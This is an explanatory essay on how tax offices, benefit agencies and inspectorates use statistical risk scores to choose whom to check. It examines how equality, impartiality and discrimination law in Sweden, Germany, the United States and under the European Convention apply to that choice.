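# Equal treatment when algorithms select people and firms for government checks

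## How public authorities choose whom to check

Tax offices, benefit agencies and inspectorates enforce rules partly by having officials check individual people and firms. A check can be a tax audit, a review of a benefit claim, or an inspection of a kitchen or a building site. No authority can check everyone the rules apply to, so each needs a way to select cases, and many now use a statistical model that estimates how likely each case is to contain an error.

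Checks raise a question of equal treatment because they burden people and firms even when the authority finds nothing wrong. If a model selects single parents, immigrants or small restaurants more often than others, those groups bear more of the burden. The authority may have a good reason for the difference, or it may come from how the model was built.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, received 161.2 million individual returns for tax year 2021 and audited 0.3% of them, according to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. That is the latest tax year for which the usual time limit on audits has run out. Twice as many auditors would still leave more than 99% of returns without an audit. The IRS's *Compliance presence* describes a decade in which the number of returns rose while audit resources fell. Staff cuts then contributed to a 30% drop in newly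 opened audits of individuals between fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. The Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA, also found a decline in compliance reviews of tax-exempt bodies, which include charities. TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) attributes most of this decline to workforce changes and the allocation of resources.

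### Tips, rules, lots and scores

The oldest way for an authority to find a case is to wait for a tip from someone such as a neighbour, a former employee or a competitor. Tips cost little and can contain facts that no database holds, but they cover only people whom someone has noticed and wants to report. Tips are also easy to misuse. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, a law review article on fraud detection in American welfare programmes, notes that abusive partners often send the state false tips to control their victims.

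A fixed rule selects every case that meets a stated condition. The IRS compares tax returns with income forms from employers and other third parties, and contacts the taxpayer when the two disagree. According to IRS figures, it closed 987,460 such cases in fiscal 2025, compared with 497,621 audits. A rule is attractive because everyone with the same discrepancy gets the same letter, but a crude condition can select the wrong cases. From 2018, the US Social Security Administration searched a commercial database for property that people receiving a benefit for the poor elderly and disabled might not have declared. Gilman reports that the search matched on first and last name alone, which is a particular problem for Hispanic Americans because a quarter of them share 26 surnames. A government audit found false matches in 7% of the search results, and correct matches that affected eligibility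 in only 4.6%.

Random selection means choosing cases by lot, with a known probability for each. It gives nobody a reason to feel singled out, and it is the only one of the four methods that lets an authority work out how common errors are among all the people it never checks. However, where errors are rare, most random checks find nothing. The IRS uses some random sampling alongside computerised screening.

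Finally, a risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely a check is to find an error or violation. Authorities usually combine scores with the other selection methods. For example, a tip may raise the priority of a case that already has a high score, and a fixed rule may remove cases that an official has recently looked at.

### How a risk-scoring system works

A benefit agency that wants to use a model to find overpayments first has to choose a target, the outcome that the model will predict. Databases rarely have a column for fraud, so the agency has to use something its files do record. This could be any overpayment, an overpayment above a set amount, or a case in which an investigator concluded that the claimant lied. The choice can change which people rank highest for checks.

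The agency then gathers past cases for which it knows the outcome. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The model's builders trained it on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Most cases with known outcomes come from earlier checks, so the agency has outcomes mainly for people someone once had a reason to check.

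For each past case, the agency also needs variables, which are facts it held before the check, such as income, household composition or earlier late reports. A model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used on welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021 had 315 variables. According to Gilman, they included the length of a person's last romantic relationship and the number of emails the person had sent to the city.

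To fit the model, a computer searches for the combination of variables that best separates past cases with an error from past cases without one. In a simple model, each variable has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Rotterdam's more elaborate model combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. In both kinds of model, the score estimates P(Y = 1 | x), the probability that a check finds an error (Y = 1) given the values x of the variables in one case. Two households with identical values therefore get identical scores, even if one reports every change on time and the other conceals a job. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) includes this feature in its definition of algorithmic risk profiling, which it describes as based mainly on group probabilities and not on conduct that concretely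 points to fraud.

The agency uses the fitted model to score everyone now on its books, ranks them by score and checks from the top. The score at which it stops is the cut-off, which usually depends more on staff numbers than on any view about how much suspicion justifies a check. An agency that can do 1,000 checks stops at the thousandth name. If it loses half its investigators, the cut-off rises even though nobody's behaviour has changed. If it has no staff to do the checks, the ranking has no use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the IRS by the audit office of the US Congress, reports an IRS official saying that the agency might not deploy a model for prioritising returns because the programme might have no staff left to do the audits.

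The last step is to record what each check found. The agency can use these records to see whether the model works and as past cases for building the next version. Agencies do not always use them this way. TIGTA's *IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* recommended in 2025 that the IRS use audit results to monitor and refine its selection models. IRS officials also told GAO that fewer audits will mean less data on outcomes, perhaps too little to retrain models reliably when tax law changes.

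### Who uses risk scores

The IRS listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in its first inventory of August 2022. GAO counts 43 of the 126 as concerning tax compliance and fraud, 18 of them already in operation, and says that recent growth includes uses that help select organisations for audit. In benefits, DWP has applied its model to advances since May 2022. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, NAO, reports estimated savings of £4.4 million. American states often buy such systems. According to a privacy group's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, cited by Gilman, one product, Thomson Reuters' Fraud Detect, is used in at least 42 states. Amnesty International describes harmful uses of risk profiling by public authorities in nine countries, including Denmark, France, Sweden and Colombia, though its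 survey covers policing and migration as well as social security. Food and workplace inspectorates can use the same method to rank premises by how likely they are to have a violation.

### Four basic rates

This invented example shows what a risk score can and cannot do. An agency pays benefits to 100,000 households, 10% of which have an error in their claim, and it can check 1,000 of them. The table compares random selection with a risk score that finds errors four times as often, and assumes that a check never misses an error.

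| | Selection by lot | Selection by risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Households with an error (base rate) | 10,000 (10%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Households checked (selection rate) | 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Checks that find an error (hit rate) | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) |
| Checks that find nothing wrong (false positives) | 900 | 600 |
| Errors that remain undiscovered | 9,900 | 9,600 |
| Chance of a check for a household without an error | 1% | 0.67% |

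The base rate is the share of the whole group that has an error, whether or not anyone finds it. The selection rate is the share of the group that the agency checks, and the hit rate is the share of checks that turn up an error. A false positive is a household that the agency checks although nothing is wrong.

The best argument for risk scores, given in the last row, is that a model that works spares households that have done nothing wrong from being checked. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official public record of that system, gives this as one of the department's reasons for using the model. The argument depends on the hit rate, which an agency has to measure. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the city's model did no better than random selection.

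A risk score can lower the average chance of a check for households without errors but raise it for one group of them. Suppose that 20,000 of the households are single parents, that their base rate is also 10%, and that 400 of the 1,000 risk-based checks fall on them. Their selection rate is 2%, against 0.75% for everyone else. If the hit rate is 40% in both groups, 240 of the 18,000 single parents without an error are checked, or 1.33%, compared with 0.5% of other households without an error. Under random selection, both figures would have been 1%. The score therefore makes checks less likely for households without errors as a whole, but more likely for the single parents among them.

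Real agencies know some of these rates much better than others. They can count whom they select, and they often set different selection rates on purpose. For tax year 2021, the IRS audited 0.1% of partnership returns and 35.9% of returns from corporations with assets of $20 billion or more. Agencies can also count how many checks find something. Of the 498,386 audits of individuals that the IRS had closed for that year, 65,979, or 13%, ended with no change to the return. This is only a rough guide to false positives, since a change can also favour the taxpayer and lead to a refund. The base rate is much harder to learn. DWP paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 and estimates that fraud and error made up between £0 and £60 million of that, or 0% to 7.5%.

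### Selection and decision

Selecting someone for a check opens a case. A later decision settles it by reclaiming money, imposing a penalty or closing the file. That decision should rest on evidence about the particular person, such as payslips or bank statements, and a risk score is not evidence of that kind. GAO found that in most of the IRS's compliance systems, the software supplies a score or a recommendation and an official then decides whether to open an audit, which produces findings only later.

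Michigan's unemployment agency removed the separation between selecting a case and deciding it. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system compared records for discrepancies and posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud and demanded up to four times the original benefit. It also averaged earnings over a whole quarter, so someone who truthfully reported a week without work could appear to have lied. More than 40,000 people faced fraud charges in this way. When the state's auditor reviewed over 22,000 of the findings, 93% did not involve fraud. If MiDAS had only selected cases for a caseworker to look into, it would have been a poor selection tool with many false positives, but without that review the false positives became debts.

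In other systems the line between selecting someone for a check and making a decision about them is less clear. In the first months of the pandemic, Fraud Detect flagged 1.1 million of the ten million unemployment claims that California had paid, and the state suspended payment on all of them. It later cleared more than 600,000. Gilman takes these figures from the complaint by the privacy group, which opposes the vendor, but if they are right, the hit rate was at most about 46%. Formally, these claimants had only been selected for a check, but for people who had just lost a job and depended on the payment, the suspension had the effect of a decision.

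### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

The mildest burden of a check is the time it takes. A person under review has to find documents, answer letters and perhaps attend an interview, and a small firm may have to pay an accountant to do this. Other checks intrude further into private life. Gilman traces American welfare checks back to the 1950s and 1960s, when some states raided homes at midnight to see whether a single mother was living with a man, and finds home visits, drug tests and intrusive questions more recently. People subjected to such checks report stress, fear and shame, and the stigma discourages others from claiming help they are entitled to.

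The most serious harms in the literature mostly follow from wrongful decisions. In Michigan, people lost homes and struggled to find work because a fraud finding appeared on background checks, and more than a thousand declared bankruptcy (Gilman's article gives this figure in one place and over 11,000 in another). These harms are not a normal result of a check, which for many people is an exchange of letters that ends without consequence. But checks can lead to wrongful decisions, so a group that is checked more often is more exposed to them.

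Repeated checks add to the burden on a household. If an agency selects 1% of households at random each year, the chance that a given household is checked two years running is one in 10,000. A household whose risk score is high because of facts that do not change, such as its size or address, can be selected every year unless the agency excludes recently checked cases.

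## Equality before the law and impartiality in enforcement

Equality before the law plainly governs the decision that ends a case, so two claimants with the same income and the same rent should get the same benefit. Its application to the earlier choice of whose claim to check is less obvious. Nobody has a right to go unchecked, and someone who has broken a rule usually cannot escape the consequences by pointing to others who got away with it. But if officials enforce a rule only against some people, only those people have to follow it in practice. Constitutional law in Sweden, Germany and the United States therefore also applies to the choice of whom to check, though in different ways and with different results.

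### The Swedish duty of objectivity and impartiality

Sweden's *The Instrument of Government* (2024), one of the country's four fundamental laws, requires courts, administrative authorities and others who perform public administration to "pay regard in their work to the equality of all before the law" and to observe objectivity and impartiality (chapter 1, article 9). The duty covers officials' work and not only their formal decisions, so it applies when an agency picks cases for a check. It also binds private bodies that carry out public functions, so an agency cannot avoid it by hiring a contractor to select cases.

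Equality in this sense means at least that an agency applies the same criteria to people in the same position. If it checks people who file late, it cannot leave out late filers who work for the municipality. Objectivity means that each criterion should be relevant to the purpose of the check. A benefit agency may take into account errors in a person's earlier claims, but not the person's complaint to a newspaper about the agency. Impartiality rules out favour and hostility, both in the official who picks a file and in the people who wrote the criteria.

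Objectivity is the hardest of these duties to apply to a statistical model. An official who chooses a criterion can usually explain why it is relevant, whereas a model uses whatever separates past errors from past correct claims, such as Rotterdam's count of emails to the city. The wording of article 9 does not settle whether such a variable is objective. Arguably, any variable that improves the prediction is objective because it serves the purpose of the check. But an agency that cannot explain why the variable predicts errors cannot rule out that it records something irrelevant, such as how often a caseworker asked the person to write in. Article 9 also leaves open what equality means when an agency can check only a small share of cases.

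### Three meanings of equal treatment

Equal treatment could mean that every person or firm has an equal chance of being checked. It could mean equal criteria, where the agency applies one rule, or one model with one cut-off, to everybody and accepts whatever selection rates result. Or it could mean equal detection, where people who have broken the rules run the same risk of being caught, whichever group they belong to.

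In an invented example, a tax office covers two districts, North and South, with 10,000 taxpayers each. Errors appear in 15% of returns in North and 5% in South. The office can check 1,000 returns in all. Its model sorts returns into risk classes and is equally accurate in both districts. In each, half the returns in the top class contain an error, as do a quarter of those in the class below. The top class holds 900 returns from North and 100 from South.

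| | Equal criteria | Equal chance for each district | Equal detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in North / South | 900 / 100 | 500 / 500 | 660 / 340 |
| Errors found in North / South | 450 / 50 | 250 / 150 | 330 / 110 |
| Share of all errors found, North / South | 30% / 10% | 17% / 30% | 22% / 22% |
| Share of correct returns checked, North / South | 5.3% / 0.5% | 2.9% / 3.7% | 3.9% / 2.4% |
| Errors found in total | 500 | 400 | 440 |

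With equal criteria, the office checks all taxpayers in the top class and no one else. Taxpayers in North are then nine times as likely to be checked as taxpayers in South, and an error in North is three times as likely to be found as one in South. Among taxpayers with correct returns, those in North are about ten times as likely to be checked as those in South.

If the office instead does 500 checks in each district, it must skip 400 top-class returns in North and check 400 returns in South that are half as likely to contain an error. Errors in South are then more likely to be found than errors in North. To catch the same share of errors in both districts, the office needs a different rule for each. It checks 660 of the 900 top-class returns in North, but the whole top class and 240 returns from the class below in South.

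The conflict arises because the office uses information about risk. If it drew 1,000 names by lot from all 20,000, everyone would have a 5% chance of a check and the office would catch 5% of the errors in each district. This would satisfy all three meanings, but the office would find about 100 errors, a fifth of what it finds using the model with a single cut-off. The three meanings would also be compatible if both districts had the same mix of risk classes. When groups differ in risk and the agency selects by risk, it has to decide which kind of equality to give up.

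### The German judgments on unenforceable taxes

Equal detection has its strongest support in German tax law. In 1991 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the income tax on interest, when rules protecting bank customers made it hard for tax offices to verify what savers declared. According to the court's official summary, reprinted in *Besteuerung von Einkünften aus Kapitalvermögen* (HVBG, 1992), equality in taxation requires both that taxpayers owe the same under the statute and that the state enforce what they owe equally.

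The court reasons that many taxes depend on what taxpayers declare about themselves, so a dishonest taxpayer can escape a tax that an honest one pays. The legislature must therefore support honesty with adequate means of verification, and may not give these up for the sake of the wider economy. If the legislature is responsible for collection rules that work against the tax so strongly that officials largely cannot enforce it, the tax itself breaches the constitution. This consequence is drastic, but it follows because a tax paid only by those who volunteer is unequal in its result, even if the statute imposes the same obligation on everyone.

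Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a tax on this ground in the *Speculative transactions tax case* (2004). A retired professor of tax law had declared a gain of 1,752 marks from short-term transactions in 1997 and challenged the tax on it. At the time, Germany taxed private investors' profits on securities held for up to six months. Federal auditors looked at about 400 cases and found that tax offices generally took investors' declarations at face value, and in most cases had not checked whether investors had declared all their gains, or any. The auditors blamed legal and practical obstacles more than negligence.

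Enforcement was difficult because private investors did not have to keep records of their trades or attach documents to their returns, and were rarely audited. Auditors from the Darmstadt tax office came across heavy securities trading at two banks and wanted to send 40 to 60 notes about it to the investors' own tax offices, but the banks refused to hand over their customers' addresses.

Nobody knew how much tax was missing, and the German Stock Institute disputed a widely quoted estimate of €1.5 billion a year as highly unrealistic. The Federal Constitutional Court decided that it did not need a figure. It asked what happens in a standard case under ordinary procedures, and in particular whether an incomplete declaration carries a suitable risk of detection. It found that risk to be slight for 1997 and 1998, and declared the tax void for those years as far as it applied to securities. The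 test is useful for thinking about risk scores because a court can apply it by examining how the system works, without first establishing the base rate.

The judgment does not require tax offices to catch the same percentage of errors everywhere. Some weak enforcement always occurs, and it can make a tax unconstitutional only if the fault lies in the structure of the law. The court also accepted that a tax office can concentrate its checks where it expects more revenue, for example on securities when share prices are rising. German equality in enforcement is therefore closer to a minimum standard. Every kind of taxpayer should face a real risk of discovery, and above that level the office may choose its checks by expected revenue.

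Later complainants found the ruling hard to extend. An investor who had declared a gain of 70,276 marks for 1999 argued that enforcement was still deficient in that year, but in 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) found no structural deficit. Challenging a tax because of a badly built risk model would probably be even harder, since the model is normally the administration's choice and not a defect in the statute. But the reasoning of the original ruling points to a danger in such models. If a type of error never produces a high score, people who make that error face as little risk of detection as the investors of 1997 did.

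### What section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code requires

Germany has written a partial answer to this danger into its tax code. The rules took effect on 1 January 2017 as part of a law on fully automated taxation, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a chapter in a book on the regulation of AI. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code allows tax authorities to use risk management systems, which are automated systems that assess whether a return needs further investigation. They may take cost into account, but every system must meet these minimum conditions:

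- It selects a sufficient number of cases at random for comprehensive review by officials.
- Officials examine the cases that the system singles out.
- Officials can also select cases for comprehensive review themselves.
- The authorities regularly review whether the system is meeting its objectives.

Random selection gives every taxpayer some risk of discovery, including those whose returns look ordinary to the software. Because it also covers returns that the system would otherwise have let through, it gives the authorities results they need for the regular review. The statute goes further than the older practice that the constitutional court described in 2004, because a random check does not require the tangible indications that officials then needed before they doubted a return. The requirement that officials examine the selected cases keeps the score separate from the tax decision, at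 least for people whom the system flags. Their power to select cases themselves is harder to assess, because it allows an experienced official to catch what the software misses but also brings back the personal discretion that a common system was supposed to reduce.

How well the conditions work depends on what officials do with the cases. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, a German state's audit office, examines how the state's tax offices handled them. Software filters every return and, if it finds no risk, can issue the tax assessment without an official seeing the return's content. If an item is new or very different from the year before, the software gives the official a prompt. Officials are generally supposed to deal only with these prompts, but they should review randomly selected returns in full. Those made up 3% of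 returns until the state cut the share to 2%, in line with other states, from tax year 2018.

The auditors looked at 488 randomly selected assessments and found mistakes or omissions by the tax offices in 293 of them, or 60%. Officials had made inquiries in only one case in five and had examined the random cases no more thoroughly than the others. Besides losing revenue, poor checks distort the evaluation of the systems, because federal and state working groups rely mostly on the random cases to evaluate and adjust them. If an official accepts a faulty return, the evaluation counts it as correct and overstates how well the filter works. The state's tax authority replied that officials had handled most of the cases before a round of training, and that more random checks were now leading to changes. Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had also reported similar problems.

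Section 88(5) also forbids the authorities to publish details of a system if this could jeopardise the consistency and lawfulness of taxation. A taxpayer who knew the thresholds, for example, could stay just below them. But secrecy also prevents taxpayers from finding out whether the criteria are relevant and the same for everyone. The German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club warned in *Einsatz von Risikomanagement-Systemen im Vollzug des Steuerrechts*, a statement on the draft law for parliament's finance committee, that full automation magnifies a system's weaknesses as well as its strengths. A distortion, intended or not, can affect the taxpayers of a whole state or a whole tax year, while a prejudiced official can affect only the files he or she handles.

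German policy has since moved further towards selection by risk. In May 2026 the federal government proposed new rules for field audits, in which officials examine a taxpayer's books, usually on business premises (Bundesregierung, 2026). Under the rules, the purpose of an audit is uniform taxation, and offices should generally select cases by risk. For the largest businesses, each audit should normally begin where the last one ended, so that no year goes unexamined, but an office may now skip an audit if the results from its automated selection system indicate that the audit is unnecessary. The upper house of parliament, the Bundesrat, approved the rules in July (*Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift der Bundesregierung für die Außenprüfung*, 2026). Neither the government nor the Bundesrat treats unequal audit rates as in themselves a breach of equality.

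### Neutral criteria in American law

American courts have dealt with the choice of whom to check mainly by limiting officials' discretion. In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to enter the working area of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. When the owner asked whether anyone had complained, the inspector said no and explained that the firm had turned up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled for the owner.

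The court relied on the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, rather than on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It was concerned that the law left inspectors in the field almost free to decide whom to search and when. The agency can get a warrant without evidence that the firm has broken a rule if it shows that it chose the firm under a general enforcement plan based on neutral sources. The court's examples of such sources were the distribution of employees across types of industry in an area and how often the agency wants to search each part of that area.

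Equality here means equal criteria. A plan can send inspectors to sawmills every year and to offices almost never, provided that someone set the criteria in advance and the inspector did not pick the firm out of spite. A risk score can fit this model quite well, since it applies the same formula to every firm. The formula may still not be neutral, because a plan that uses past complaints or violations carries over any bias in those records. The ruling protects firms from unwanted entry to their premises but does little for a taxpayer who gets a letter asking for receipts.

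### Why selective enforcement is hard to prove

Someone who believes that officials singled them out unfairly can rely on equal protection, but the Supreme Court has made such claims very difficult. *Wayte v. United States* (1985) concerned a young man who refused to register for military service and wrote to tell the government. Hundreds of thousands of others had not registered either. Under a policy of passive enforcement, the government prosecuted only people who reported themselves or whom others reported. In practice, it prosecuted outspoken opponents of registration but not silent ones.

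The court upheld the prosecution. A claimant must prove that the policy had a discriminatory effect and that officials had a discriminatory purpose. Officials must have chosen the policy at least partly because it would harm the group, not merely despite knowing that it would. The court accepted as sufficient the government's defense that the policy was a cheap way to find cases and prove defendants' intent.

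In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the obstacle came earlier, when the defendants asked to see the government's files. The defendants, who were black and charged with crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles, believed that prosecutors had selected them by race. They produced a study showing that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases that the local public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court held that this did not entitle them to the files, because they first had to produce some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races but had not.

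That requirement is somewhat circular, because officials usually hold the best evidence about the people they passed over. Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought the defendants had shown enough for the trial judge to demand an explanation. The majority was cautious because prosecutors would otherwise have to defend their priorities in court whenever a defendant produced a lopsided statistic. Both cases concern criminal prosecutions, where courts are especially reluctant to interfere, but lower courts generally apply the same test to regulatory enforcement.

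For risk scores, the requirement of purpose matters most. Suppose an agency trains a model to recover as much money as possible, finds that it selects members of one ethnic group at three times the usual rate, and keeps using it because it works. Under *Wayte*, knowing about that result does not by itself amount to discriminatory purpose. Discrimination law can reach some unintended effects, but under separate rules. In the German case, by contrast, the professor won because the system let others escape, and did not have to show what any official had wanted.

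### Political names as selection criteria

The best-known American failure of impartiality in selection began in 2010, when IRS staff who handled applications for tax-exempt status started searching for groups with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names, terms associated with a conservative protest movement. They passed these applications to specialists for closer review. At one stage the criteria also covered groups concerned with government spending, debt or taxes, and groups that criticised how the country was run.

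The IRS had a legitimate reason to look at political activity, because many of the groups wanted a tax status that allows some campaigning but not as the main activity. TIGTA, the inspector general for tax, concluded in May 2013 that the criteria were inappropriate because they selected groups by name and policy position instead of by activity. Staff explained that "Tea Party" had been shorthand for political cases in general. But this shorthand treats two groups with identical activities differently if only one has the phrase in its name, which is a failure of both equal criteria and impartiality.

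The closer review placed a considerable burden on applicants. By December 2012 the IRS had approved 108 of the 296 applications that TIGTA examined and had rejected none. Applicants had withdrawn 28, and 160 were still open, some after more than three years. The IRS had asked many groups for information it did not need, including the names of donors. TIGTA saw no sign of significant campaign activity in about 31% of the case files.

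In a second report in September 2017, TIGTA examined other criteria that the IRS had used between 2004 and 2013. These included "Progressive", "Occupy" and the successors of ACORN, a left-leaning network of community organisers. The report weakens the view that the IRS targeted only one side, although it does not show that both sides suffered equally. The method is still objectionable because a list that names groups on both the left and the right selects by political identity.

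In October 2017 the government settled lawsuits by conservative groups, and the IRS apologised in one of the settlements. Those groups had an advantage over the defendants in *Armstrong* because IRS staff had written the names down and an inspector general with access to the files had published them. A statistical model could give the same groups extra weight based on their addresses, founding dates or sources of income, leaving no list of names to find.

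## How discrimination law tests a selection method

The American test is for discriminatory purpose, so a model that disadvantages a group by accident would normally pass it. European law covers effects as well as motives. European courts ask whether a difference in treatment follows a protected ground, whether selection puts people at a disadvantage, and whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. If the answers point to discrimination, the authority must show that its method serves a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate. Most rulings concern officers who pick people out of a crowd, but the same questions apply to a risk score, and some are easier to answer for software.

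### Protected grounds

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, language, religion, political opinion, social origin and property, and ends its list with "other status". In a guide to its case law, the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention, describes the list as open. The court also recognises discrimination by association. When Croatian authorities ignored a child's disability in deciding whether his father could have tax relief on a suitably adapted home, the court treated this as disability discrimination against the father. A risk score that counts a child's disability against the whole household could raise the same issue.

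National statutes can be narrower. In *A Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm* (Zußner 2026), lawyers from different countries apply their own law to an invented case in which a government's fraud model flags an unemployed man and critics say the model discriminates against foreigners. The German contributors note that Germany's General Equal Treatment Act covers ethnic origin, sex, religion, disability and age, among other grounds, but not nationality, employment status or social standing.

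Firms can rarely point to a protected ground, because discrimination statutes do not usually list size or sector. In a 2025 French case about tax on gains from exchanging securities, the European Court of Human Rights gave the state wide discretion, partly because the rules distinguished between kinds of transaction rather than between taxpayers' nationalities. A tax office that audits restaurants more often than dental practices probably needs only a reasonable explanation. But if most owners of the selected kind of restaurant share an ethnic origin, choosing that sector may indirectly discriminate against them.

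### When a check is a disadvantage

Article 14 applies only where the facts touch on another Convention right. For benefits, this is often the right to property, through which the European Court of Human Rights has applied Article 14 to various welfare payments. For the 20 states that have ratified it, Protocol 12 to the Convention removes this requirement and covers any act of a public authority, including its use of discretion.

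When a check ends without consequence, the relevant right is respect for private life. In July 2012, two German police officers checked the papers of Biplab Basu, a German citizen of Indian origin, and his daughter on a train that had just crossed the Czech border. He said they were the only dark-skinned people in the carriage and the only ones the officers checked. An officer called the check random and later mentioned cigarette smuggling, but said he did not suspect Basu of it. The German courts refused to rule on the discrimination claim because the check had lasted only a few minutes and was over, so in their view Basu no longer had a legitimate interest in a judgment.

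In *Case of Basu v. Germany* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights held that not every identity check on a member of a minority is serious enough to affect private life. A check is serious enough if the person has an arguable claim that officers chose them for physical or ethnic characteristics. The same brief check on a train can therefore be a legal injury to only one of two passengers, because the injury depends partly on why officers chose the person.

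This reasoning less clearly covers a letter asking a benefit claimant for bank statements, because the court also relied on the fact that the check happened in public, which can damage a person's reputation and self-respect. Nobody else sees the letter. A claimant has a better argument if the agency suspends payment during the review, since this affects property. The court does not treat every inconvenience as discrimination. Pupils from Romania's Hungarian minority had to sit two more final exams than ethnic Romanians over the same number of days, and the court found that the extra burden was not significant enough to count as discrimination.

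A biased selection does not necessarily invalidate the check's findings. In the invented fraud case, the German contributors conclude that the man must repay the benefit if he cannot prove he was entitled to it, even if the model unlawfully singled out foreigners. German administrative law has no general rule that excludes evidence because of how officials came to look for it. Zußner thinks an Austrian court could set the decision aside if its outcome was discriminatory. Under the German approach, the people with the best complaint about a biased model are those it wrongly flagged, but they have no repayment order to appeal against, so, like Basu, they have to persuade a court to examine a check that is already over.

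### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination is direct if an authority treats people in similar situations differently because of a protected ground. It is indirect if a neutral rule or practice has a disproportionately harmful effect on a protected group and the authority cannot justify it. An authority can discriminate indirectly without intending to.

Two rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, on schooling and jury service, show how a selection method can discriminate indirectly. Czech schools gave all children the same tests to decide who belonged in special schools for pupils with learning disabilities. The tests had been designed with the majority population in mind, and a disproportionate number of Roma children ended up in special schools. In Malta, the law made men and women equally eligible for jury service, but hardly any women served because of how officials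 compiled the lists and granted exemptions. The Court found discrimination in both cases. An authority that uses risk scores applies one method to everyone, as the Czech schools did, and that method can carry over old administrative habits, as the Maltese lists did.

A choice can be direct discrimination even if the protected ground is only one of the reasons for it. The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, a military police force, checks some of the passengers who arrive from other countries in Europe's passport-free Schengen area. Its officers used profiles of current migration routes and could consider ethnic appearance along with indicators such as a traveller's route, companions and behaviour. A district court accepted this in 2021, reasoning that ethnicity was one factor among several. The Court of Appeal of The Hague overturned that judgment in *Amnesty Netherlands c.s. v The State of the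 Netherlands* (2023).

The appeal judges applied a "but for" test, which asks whether officers would have selected the person without the ethnic characteristic. The state insisted that officers used ethnicity only where necessary, but this argument worked against it, because ethnicity can be necessary to a selection only if it changes who gets selected. In one of the state's own examples, officers looking for Vietnamese stowaways notice two people of Asian appearance walking among parked lorries at three in the morning. The lorries and the hour add to the suspicion, but by the state's account the officers would not have checked the pair without their Asian appearance.

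This test is easier to apply to a model than to an officer's memory. Suppose an agency checks everyone with a score above 0.60, and foreign birth adds 0.02 to the score. The agency can recalculate every score without that addition. Anyone whose score then falls to 0.60 or lower was selected because of foreign birth, even though other variables account for nearly all of the score. A variable with a small weight can therefore still decide the outcome for people close to the cut-off.

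Deleting the variable ends this kind of direct discrimination but not necessarily the difference in selection rates, because other variables can contain the same information. Amnesty International points out that a whole profile can correlate with ethnic origin even if no single variable in it does so strongly. Amnesty, an advocacy group, classifies the use of proxy variables for race as direct discrimination, but many lawyers would treat the use of a neutral variable as indirect discrimination unless the variable is practically inseparable from the protected ground. The classification matters most under EU equality directives, which generally allow direct discrimination only under listed exceptions. Under the Convention, an authority can try to justify either kind.

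### Justifying the method

The aim is seldom in dispute. Everyone in the Dutch case accepted that the state may act against illegal residence. A benefit agency may likewise look for overpayments. But human rights bodies have refused to accept administrative inconvenience, long tradition or stereotypes as reasons for unequal treatment, so arguing that a model was already in use is a poor defence.

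A method is suitable if it helps to achieve the aim. The Dutch state argued that ethnic characteristics could sometimes indicate a person's nationality. The Court of Appeal of The Hague found this insufficient. Nationality is a legal status that officers cannot normally read from a face, and the state had not indicated how often appearance was a correct guide. For a risk score, the equivalent evidence would be the hit rate. An agency that has never measured it, or that finds no improvement over random selection, will struggle to show that its method is suitable.

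A method is necessary if no alternative that discriminates less would achieve the aim. The Dutch state cited a pilot study in which checks became completely ineffective once officers stopped using intelligence about migration routes. The judges said this was the wrong comparison, because the claimants objected only to the use of ethnicity in intelligence-led checks. The state needed to compare such checks with and without the use of ethnicity.

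The same comparison is possible for a single variable in a model. In an invented example, an agency uses a model to choose 1,000 households to check out of 100,000, of which 20,000 are headed by someone born abroad. When the model includes the length of time at the current address, the checks find 400 errors, and 500 of the checks are on foreign-born households. Without that variable, the checks find 390 errors, and 300 are on foreign-born households. The full model finds four times as many errors as random selection, but to justify the variable the agency can point only to the ten extra errors, which come with 200 more checks on foreign-born households.

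A selection method is proportionate in the narrow sense if those ten errors are worth the extra burden. That would depend on how much money the errors involve and on what a check entails. A short letter is easier to justify than a home visit or a suspended payment. No court has set how much money justifies a given burden.

### Very weighty reasons

Courts apply these steps more strictly to some grounds than to others. For race and ethnic origin, the European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty reasons", so the aim, suitability, necessity and proportionality must all meet demanding standards. A difference in treatment based exclusively or to a decisive extent on ethnic origin cannot be justified.

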